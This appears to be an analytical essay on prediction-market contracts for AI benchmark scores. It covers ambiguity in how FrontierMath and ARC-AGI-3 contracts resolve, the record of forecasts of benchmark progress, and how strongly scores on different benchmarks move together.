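In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. henry reports that Astra also solved the one problem no AI system had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Whether this satisfies the 90% contract depends on how one reads the rules.

| Reading of "the FrontierMath Exam" | Score | At least 90%? |
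|---|---|---|
| Original Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% (GPT-5.5 Pro, April) | No |
| Corrected Tiers 1–3 | 87% (Fable 5, June) and 87.7% (GPT-5.5 Pro, June) | Not on these scores |
| Corrected Tier 4 | 90.2% (Fable 5) and 97.6% (Astra) | Yes |
| Corrected Tiers 1–4 together | Astra needs 89.1% on Tiers 1–3 | Depends on its Tiers 1–3 score |

Under the third reading, Fable 5 had already passed the 90% threshold. Epoch scored it at 88% in June (36 of 41 Tier 4 problems) and later at 90.2% (37 of 41), so a single problem decides whether the contract pays $1 or nothing. The last reading combines the 41 Tier 4 problems with the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3. A system must solve 294 of these 326 to reach 90%. Astra solved 40 in Tier 4, so it would need 254 of the 285 in the lower tiers.

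Astra probably clears 90% on Tiers 1–3 too, since Fable 5 did about equally well on those tiers and the harder Tier 4, where Astra is well ahead of it. But this is an inference, and the contract requires a published score. It is unclear whether Polymarket has settled the contract early or will wait until the end of December. A proposal to settle early based on Tier 4 alone would invite a dispute, which UMA holders would have to decide by vote. Larger contracts have had similar trouble. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes doubts about whether the platforms can settle their contracts cleanly, after more than $170 million of bets on a ceasefire.

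The final months of such a contract are nearly useless for tracking AI progress. Once a score has satisfied one reading of the terms, any gap between the price and $1 reflects uncertainty about how the vote will go as much as uncertainty about the models.

### Two scores on one day

Whether a contract pays can also depend on which harness is used to test the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive test without instructions. A contract on 80% would pay only on the second score.

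In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. The gap in scores is largest when the model reasons little at each step. At the "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter.

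The Standard score is better for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score may better reflect what Astra can do for a customer, who can also use OpenAI's features. ARC Prize plans to put both scores on its leaderboard with labels, so a contract that refers only to "the leaderboard score" will remain ambiguous.

The cost of running a system can also affect how a contract resolves. In July, the notes on ARC Prize's leaderboard limited it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Astra's 62.7% score cost about $26,000 and its 99.9% score about $19,000, so neither would have appeared under that rule. A contract tied strictly to the leaderboard could have resolved No despite Astra's near-perfect score.

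### Whose figure counts

Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had the same disagreement. OpenAI had reported 32% for its o3-mini model, using an internal harness and Python, while Epoch's figure was less than half that. An earlier market had already paid out based on the 32% figure. One trader objected that a score is meaningless unless every model is tested under the same conditions, and that companies have strong reasons to make their results look good. Another replied that OpenAI had disclosed that its setup was different and had not cheated, and that complete AI systems, including their software and computing time, are what will matter in practice.

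The second trader has a point about practical value, but the first trader's view is closer to what a leading indicator needs. If the harness changes between one score and the next, the rise reflects both progress in the model and money spent on the test. No one can tell how much each contributed without running both models with both harnesses.

This market took its answer from AI Digest, a separate organisation that ran a forecasting survey with the same question. AI Digest's rules allowed elaborate harnesses but excluded those that gave AI an unfair advantage over people. For example, computing could cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same task to the same standard. A system also could not submit many answers and have the grader pick out a correct one (pass@k). A system that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success in ten independent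 attempts.

Counting success over many systems inflates results in a similar way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that by October 2025, AI systems had together solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once. This figure was a useful estimate of what might soon be possible, but no single system had scored 57%. Similarly, AI systems have now together solved 100% of Tier 4, although Astra's score is 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds that score to 98%, which would be enough to cause a dispute over a contract with a 98% threshold.

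### Scores that a developer does not publish

A company can also decide how a contract resolves by not publishing a score. OpenAI reported no result for its model Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). Astra may have done badly, OpenAI may not have run the test, or it may consider the test out of date. A contract requiring a published GDPval score would resolve No in all three cases.

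Prices for such contracts combine the chance of a high score with the chance that anyone publishes it. In August, Polymarket had contracts on Astra's "debut" score on Humanity's Last Exam. Orrery's *Will OpenAI's Astra model debut with a Humanity's Last Exam score of 60% or higher?* listed a price of 24 cents for 60% or more, and Orrery's *The market moved* listed 50 cents for 50% or more. Another Orrery page listed 79 cents for 40% or more. If traders were sure that any published score would be at least 40%, the remaining 21% would be the chance that no score is published. The chance of 60% or more, given publication, would then be 24/79, or 30%. If traders were instead sure that a score would be published, that chance would be 24%. We can't tell from the prices which case is right, and they are weak evidence anyway, with only about $60 of standing offers behind the 24-cent price.

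### Rules that avoid these faults

A safer threshold contract might read as follows:

> This contract pays $1 if, by 11:59 p.m. New York time on 31 December 2027, Epoch AI's public table shows a score of at least 90.0%, before rounding, for any AI system on the private problems of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 2. Epoch AI must have run the test itself, in its published harness, with one submitted answer per problem. Developers' own figures and press reports do not count. If Epoch AI announces a change to more than 1% of the problems or answers, trading stops and each contract settles at its average price over the week before the announcement.

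The last rule, settling at the earlier price, is the least familiar, but it keeps repairs to the test out of the forecast. If the 90% contract had been tied to the original problems, correct answers could have earned only about 58%. Letting it follow the corrected problems paid people because the test was repaired. Settling at the earlier price avoids both results, but it has two drawbacks. A trader who was about to be proved right misses the full payout, and anyone who hears of an announcement in advance has a reason to sell overpriced contracts first.

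If a contract requires an independent run by Epoch, it may pay months after the ability exists, because Epoch can't test a model that a company keeps to itself. For a contract on a named model, the exchange could list a second contract on whether Epoch publishes any score for that model by the same date. Dividing the first contract's price by the second's gives the chance of a high score if Epoch publishes one.

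A contract needs fewer rules when the benchmark is better designed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) sets 68 unsolved conjectures and requires a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. All systems get the same problems, work without human help and have a budget of $300 per problem. The benchmark has no answer key that could contain errors, although a person could still make a mistake when translating a conjecture into Lean. Astra solved two of the 68. A contract on any system solving at least ten under the same budget would leave much less to argue about than one on "the FrontierMath Exam".

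## How accurate forecasts of benchmark scores have been

Careful rules can make a contract pay out on the right event, but its price is useful only if traders can predict AI benchmark scores. Few benchmark contracts have reached their end dates, so most of the evidence comes from Metaculus and surveys. The accuracy of those forecasts is indirect evidence of how accurate market prices are, because traders use much the same public information.

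### Crowd forecasts on Metaculus

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. Its 111 questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Forecasters gave a probability distribution over the possible answers, and Prieto checked for bias by finding where the true answer fell in it. If the crowd put a 90% chance on a score below 60%, and the best score turned out to be 60%, the answer fell at the 90th percentile. With an unbiased crowd, the answers should spread evenly over the percentiles. If too many land in the upper half, the forecasts were too low.

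Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though this error could be due to chance.

The overestimates may have little to do with AI. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is more relevant here, but most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

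The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus' log score compares the probability forecasters gave the true answer with the probability a uniform distribution would have given it, so a score of zero is no better than a uniform guess. The average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities won't always do so. For the sum of two dice, such a forecaster beats a uniform guess only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. Accuracy didn't fall as the gap between a question's closing and its answer grew, and it didn't improve with more forecasters, although every question had at least 25.

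Metaculus had defended its record earlier in 2023, after a critic described its AI forecasts as near chance. It scored its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. For the yes-or-no questions, it used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The Community Prediction scored 0.207, and a second average, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182.

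Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of *q* × (1 − *q*) on an event with probability *q*, which is 0.21 when *q* is 30%. A score of 0.207 can therefore reflect good calibration, even though always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions and found that a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. On the numerical questions, the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold was 0.096, against 0.172 for a uniform guess.

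Metaculus makes a good case that its forecasts beat a uniform guess, but anyone with a chart of past benchmark scores could probably do that too. Its questions also covered export bans, new laws and funding for AI companies, so its accuracy scores can't show whether the crowd was too cautious about benchmarks.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, whom AI Digest had found mainly through X and its newsletter. Almost three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

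| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench has no percentage scale. A score of 0 matches the code that the system starts from, and 1 matches a human expert's solution.

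The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model made it easier. While the survey was open, o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 forecasters answered after o3, so most had to foresee a rise of 16 points on FrontierMath rather than 38. The result of 40.7% comes from the original problems, before Epoch corrected the answer key. The respondents were almost exactly right about the published score, but they probably underestimated the mathematical ability behind it.

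Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. According to Epoch, some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate the trend in past scores. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, since skill at cyberattacks would bring them more scrutiny. These respondents underestimated companies' willingness to publish.

The respondents did much worse on revenue than on most of the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the gap arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch puts the year-end total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2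 billion.

People who forecast benchmark scores accurately were not necessarily right about what would follow from them. Survey respondents overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

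AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. It closed on 25 January and covers the whole year, so the final results won't be known until the year ends.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest among 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI and other fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI scores, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

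| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because a general improvement in language models makes all of them more likely. The forecasting errors are therefore closer to one large mistake about language models than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500.

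The same forecasters expected green hydrogen to get cheaper than it did and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so their caution did not extend to all technology. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts did slightly better than the no-change formula but did not beat the trend. This comparison may not hold for AI scores, since many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened.

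The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy research. In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

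That looks like five years of progress in a few weeks partly because the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out in a comment that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. Those models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some AI system could solve. A forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, so it was off by about three. That is a smaller miss than the percentages suggest, but the experts had expected the gap to take years to close.

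The panel made a similar mistake about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The best system's horizon was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the predicted rise had therefore happened before the survey closed.

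Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts as a member of this panel in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. The corrected answer key accounts for part of the rise from 40% to 94%, but not for the first 40%. AI Digest's respondents had predicted the end-of-2025 score almost exactly, months before the panel made forecasts that were far too low.

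Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI research becoming automated and then accelerating. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. Both men work at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, so they were grading their own work.

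### The short record of market prices

Prices from well before the outcome are hard to find for most benchmark contracts that have ended. The table gives the probability that traders put on what eventually happened.

| What happened | Date of price | Implied probability | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 was 30% or more | January 2025 | 89% | Manifold |
| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 was 40–45% | 12 February 2025 | 12% | Manifold |
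| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 was 40–45% | Late October 2025 | 9% | Manifold |
| OpenAI scored 60% or more on FrontierMath by June 2026 (probable) | 18 April 2026 | 62% | Polymarket |
| OpenAI scored 70% or more on FrontierMath by June 2026 (probable) | 18 April 2026 | 23% | Polymarket |

The two Polymarket outcomes are marked probable because they depend on when Epoch's own table showed GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the corrected problems. Other contracts have a known outcome but no useful early price. For example, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes on 31 January 2025, after OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini.

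Five rows about one benchmark are too few to show whether prices are calibrated. If *n* independent contracts trade at 40 cents and each has a 40% chance of paying out, the share that pay out will typically differ from 40% by √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*), which is 22 percentage points for five contracts and 5 for a hundred. Detecting a bias of ten points with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred independent contracts, but contracts on the same test, or on the same company's next model, are far from independent.

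The two middle rows show that traders erred in opposite directions at different times, which the probabilities for a single score range don't show. In February 2025, traders gave an 86% chance to a score of 40% or more, and their median forecast was about 56%. By late October, two months before the deadline, they gave it a 27% chance, and their median was below 35%. The result was 40.7%, so traders were too optimistic in February and too pessimistic in October, when they should have known more. The February price comes from a small version of the market with cash prizes, so different people may have set the two prices. The dispute over OpenAI's own 32% score would also have affected how far traders thought the score had to rise.

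Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which uses the corresponding question in AI Digest's 2026 survey, will provide a sixth row when it settles. In both February and May 2026, traders gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance, though their median forecast rose from about 64% to 68%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, far above that median. But the rules let the question follow an updated set of problems if the difficulty is comparable, and GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled on the corrected set, so much of the forecasting error may come from corrections to the answer key. AI Digest's limit on computing costs also applies, so the published score of 97.6% does not completely settle the question.

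Broader studies of calibration offer larger samples, but they mix benchmarks with everything else. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covers 4,215 resolved markets with an AI tag, of which 31.8% resolved Yes. It uses a skill score,

skill = 1 − Brier score / (*r* × (1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the share of markets that resolved Yes. Someone who knew only that share and gave it as the forecast every time would score 0, and a perfect forecaster would score 1. The AI markets scored 0.17 three days after opening, 0.31 halfway through and 0.64 three days before resolution. Early prices were therefore only a little better than knowing how often such markets resolve Yes.

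Over all topics, early prices were about eight points too high, whereas survey forecasts of benchmark scores were too cautious. Markets on people's New Year's resolutions probably explain much of this excess. The analysis is also flawed because its author excluded markets that ended with fewer than three traders or lasted under a week, which nobody could have known when the early prices formed. After a reader pointed this out, the author agreed and decided to withdraw the post, so its figures are tentative.

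Nobody appears to have published a similar breakdown of AI benchmark contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi. The nearest substitute is the Technology category in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket study, where buyers of cheap contracts lost money. But traders could overpay for long shots in general and still underprice contracts on high benchmark scores.

### Whether traders underprice saturation

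Some traders think there is an easy profit in contracts on benchmark saturation, which they consider too cheap once scores pass about 10%. They argue that people judge how long a model will take to reach a human-level score by how far it is from that score. On a test that experts find hard, going from 10% to 90% feels like going from a student to a professor, so people expect it to take years. In the traders' view, a score above 10% proves that models can already do the kind of task involved, and more of the same work will soon bring them close to a perfect score.

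The shape of a typical score curve gives the argument some support. If a model's odds of solving a task, *s* / (1 − *s*) for a score *s*, grow by the same factor each year, its score follows an S-shaped curve. The odds are 1 to 49 at a score of 2%, 1 to 9 at 10%, even at 50%, and 9 to 1 at 90%. Going from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by 5.4, and going from 10% to 50% multiplies them by 9.

If the first step took a year, the curve would reach 50% about 1.3 years later and 90% another 1.3 years after that. Someone who instead expects eight more points every year would predict 50% in five years and 90% in ten. Todd says he made a related mistake in his early forecasts by not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

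The LEAP forecasts and Todd's FrontierMath forecast fit this explanation, but the Olympiad is a less clear case. Market odds on an AI gold medal in 2025 reportedly fell from about 50% to 26% in the week before the result, although the best public model already scored around 30% on that year's problems. Traders may have underestimated how fast scores rise in the middle of the curve. But they also had reason to doubt that any company would enter and report a result, since none had announced an attempt.

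SWE-bench Verified is the clearest counterexample. Its best score was already 71.7%, well past the supposed turning point, when most respondents answered the AI Digest survey. Some argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Others said that coding suits reasoning models and that companies work especially hard on this test. Epoch thinks these arguments were broadly right, but the median forecast of 88% was still seven points too high, with a predicted gain of 16 points against an actual gain of 9.

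It is unclear why progress was so slow. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI later found broken tasks in an audit, which makes a lower maximum achievable score more plausible. Either way, the median respondent expected a single system to solve slightly more problems than all the models Epoch tested had solved together.

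The survey's other results also make it hard to turn the S-curve into a trading rule. During 2025 the odds of solving a task grew 8.5-fold on Cybench (the median forecast implied 3.0-fold), 8.2-fold on OSWorld (4.6), 2.2-fold on FrontierMath (2.1) and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench (2.9). A trader who bought every contract on a score of 90% by the end of 2025 would have lost on all four tests, although all four scores began the year above 20%. The underpricing argument concerns how soon a test saturates, and a contract with six months left can be overpriced on a test that will saturate in eighteen months.

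### Why an unsteady bias is worse than a large one

Suppose a market forecasts scores of 30%, 50% and 70% on three tests, and the results are 42%, 61% and 83%. The forecasts are poor, but adding 12 points to each brings it within a point of the result. A steady bias matters even less to someone who only follows changes. If the forecast is always 12 points too low, a 20-point rise in the forecast still means a 20-point rise in the expected score.

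Correcting the AI Digest forecasts for their average error doesn't make them more accurate. On the four tests with percentage scores, the result minus the forecast was −7 points for SWE-bench, +20 for Cybench, +13 for OSWorld and +1 for FrontierMath, and the root-mean-square error was 12.3 points. Adjusting each forecast by the average error on the other three tests increases the root-mean-square error to 14.0 points. It moves the SWE-bench forecast from 88% to 99%, further from the actual score of 80.9%. The correction would have worked if the bias had been steady, though four tests are a tiny sample.

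The bias also depends on who is forecasting. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to results that happened, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. If people who think like the superforecasters leave a small market and people who agree with *AI 2027* join it, the price of a high score could rise from 20 to 45 cents without any news about AI. A reader who sees only the price would mistake this rise for a sign of progress.

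People also learn from their mistakes, which makes corrections based on past errors unreliable. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had stopped making the errors behind his low forecasts, and that his accuracy improved. Anyone still adding points to his forecasts would then have overshot. Similarly, a reader who marked down Manifold's October FrontierMath forecast because the February 2025 one was too high would have made it worse.

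## How closely scores on different benchmarks move together

Even a perfect forecast of next year's FrontierMath score is informative about abilities beyond mathematics only if models that do well on FrontierMath also tend to do well on other tests. Studies with samples of 19 to more than 4,000 models have nearly always found this tendency on tests of ability. It is less clear how much it helps someone reading a market price, because newer models beat older ones on almost everything, and people already expect that without a market.

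### Correlation and the common factor

The correlation between two benchmarks measures how far the models that score above average on one also score above average on the other. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model's score on one test determines its score on the other, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. Many researchers prefer a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, because scores bunch together near a test's floor and ceiling.

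Suppose many models have taken three tests, and the correlations are 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.63 between mathematics and science, and 0.56 between coding and science. One shared ability could produce all three numbers. Write each model's score on test *i*, measured in standard deviations from the average, as

score<sub>*i*</sub> = *λ<sub>i</sub>* × *g* + rest<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *g* is the common factor, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the test's loading, and the rest is specific to that test. If the specific parts have nothing to do with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for science fit exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

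A benchmark with a higher loading is a better signal of scores on other benchmarks. A model that is one standard deviation above average in mathematics should be 0.72 standard deviations above average in coding, while a model with the same lead in science should be only 0.56 above. The square of a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the common factor explains, which is 81% for mathematics, 64% for coding and 49% for science, or 65% on average.

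Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so this example doesn't test whether the benchmarks share a common factor. Ten benchmarks would test it, because ten loadings would have to explain 45 correlations.

Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance. It doesn't separate shared variance from what is specific to one test, so it gives larger percentages. In the example, the first component captures 76% of the variance, against 65% for the common factor. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. Even with five unrelated tests, the first component would capture at least 20%. A figure of 90% from one study and 75% from another may therefore reflect a similar degree of shared variance.

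### Capability minus difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a common factor for granted and estimates where each model stands on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = *σ*(*α<sub>b</sub>* × (*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)), with *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

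A model scores 50% when its capability, *C<sub>m</sub>*, equals the benchmark's difficulty, *D<sub>b</sub>*. The slope, *α<sub>b</sub>*, is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty.

The table shows the expected scores on two invented tests, both with a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, so the gap between rows is a little under a year's progress.

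| Capability | Easier test (difficulty 1.5) | Harder test (difficulty 2.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 99% | 82% |

A single ability drives the scores in both columns, yet the gains in percentage points look unrelated. Between capabilities of 1.5 and 2.0, the easier test gains 32 points and the harder one 13, and in the next step the gains are roughly reversed. The odds of solving a task, however, rise by a factor of 4.5 at every step on both tests. A reader who compares raw point gains could easily conclude that two benchmarks have nothing in common when they measure the same thing.

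Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The predictions depend only on differences in capability, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Both percentages measure how well the formula fits the same scores used to estimate its parameters.

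In a harder test, Ho and colleagues used their capability index to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variance. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, though on only about ten models, while SWE-bench Verified was worse than no predictor. This suggests that an index tracks other abilities better than a typical single benchmark does, but a prediction-market contract pays out on a single benchmark.

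### Estimates of the common factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size, measured by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values).

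In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They compared the real data with random data of the same shape to decide how many factors to keep, and only this one was larger than chance would produce.

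*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a higher figure, 90%, from a principal component analysis of 19 models on five older benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The sample is small because few models had been tested on all five.

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. The small gap suggests that a model's mathematics score is informative about its coding ability. But Epoch included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, and with five models even a correlation of 0.9 could fairly easily be due to chance.

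Most of the tests in these samples resemble examinations, so we can learn little from them about work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers work better. It uses 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard, and four of them, including GDPval, stand in for paid professional work or for tasks with many steps. Across the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79. The four work-like tests correlated with the academic ones almost as closely as with one another, and they formed no separate factor. However, the same model can appear several times at different effort settings, and more effort may raise many scores at once, which could inflate the correlations.

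### What one dimension leaves out

A common factor explains less of the variation in scores when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The first component captured only about half of the variance. The tests cover video, games and computer use as well as short-answer questions. Many scores were missing and Epoch estimated them from similar models, so the figure is partly an assumption.

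The benchmarks that appear most often in contracts had weights in the lower half on the first component. Among the 12 benchmarks that Epoch lists, GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, 0.30, and several others were close to that. FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 had 0.25, SWE-bench Verified had 0.23, and FrontierMath Tier 4 had the smallest, 0.19. Tier 4's weight may be low simply because most models in the sample scored close to zero on it, which leaves little variation to explain.

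Epoch's second component had borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works through a long task on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". A model can therefore move ahead in office work while falling behind in advanced mathematics, relative to its general level. Similarly, Ho and colleagues' formula underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified.

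A dominant first component is compatible with two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that raises every score as it grows, or developers may be working on each skill separately but at the same time. An Epoch article interprets Claudiness as slight evidence for separate work. The cause matters for prediction because correlations from separate work would last only as long as companies kept investing in every skill together.

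In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested several structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They measured how far each structure's predicted correlations were from the real ones, where lower is better. They also measured how well each structure separated right from wrong answers that had not been used to fit it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

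| Structure | Mismatch | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

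Hardy and colleagues prefer a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, known as a bifactor model. The most flexible structure fitted the correlations slightly better but predicted unseen answers much worse, a sign that it had fitted noise. In the bifactor model, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*σ*(*a<sub>j</sub>* × *g<sub>i</sub>* + *c<sub>j</sub>* × *s<sub>ik</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*),

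where *g<sub>i</sub>* is its general ability, *s<sub>ik</sub>* is its specific ability on benchmark *k*, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the question's difficulty, and *a<sub>j</sub>* and *c<sub>j</sub>* set how much each ability counts. A score can therefore rise for two reasons, and only a rise in *g* carries over to other benchmarks. A contract on the score pays the same either way.

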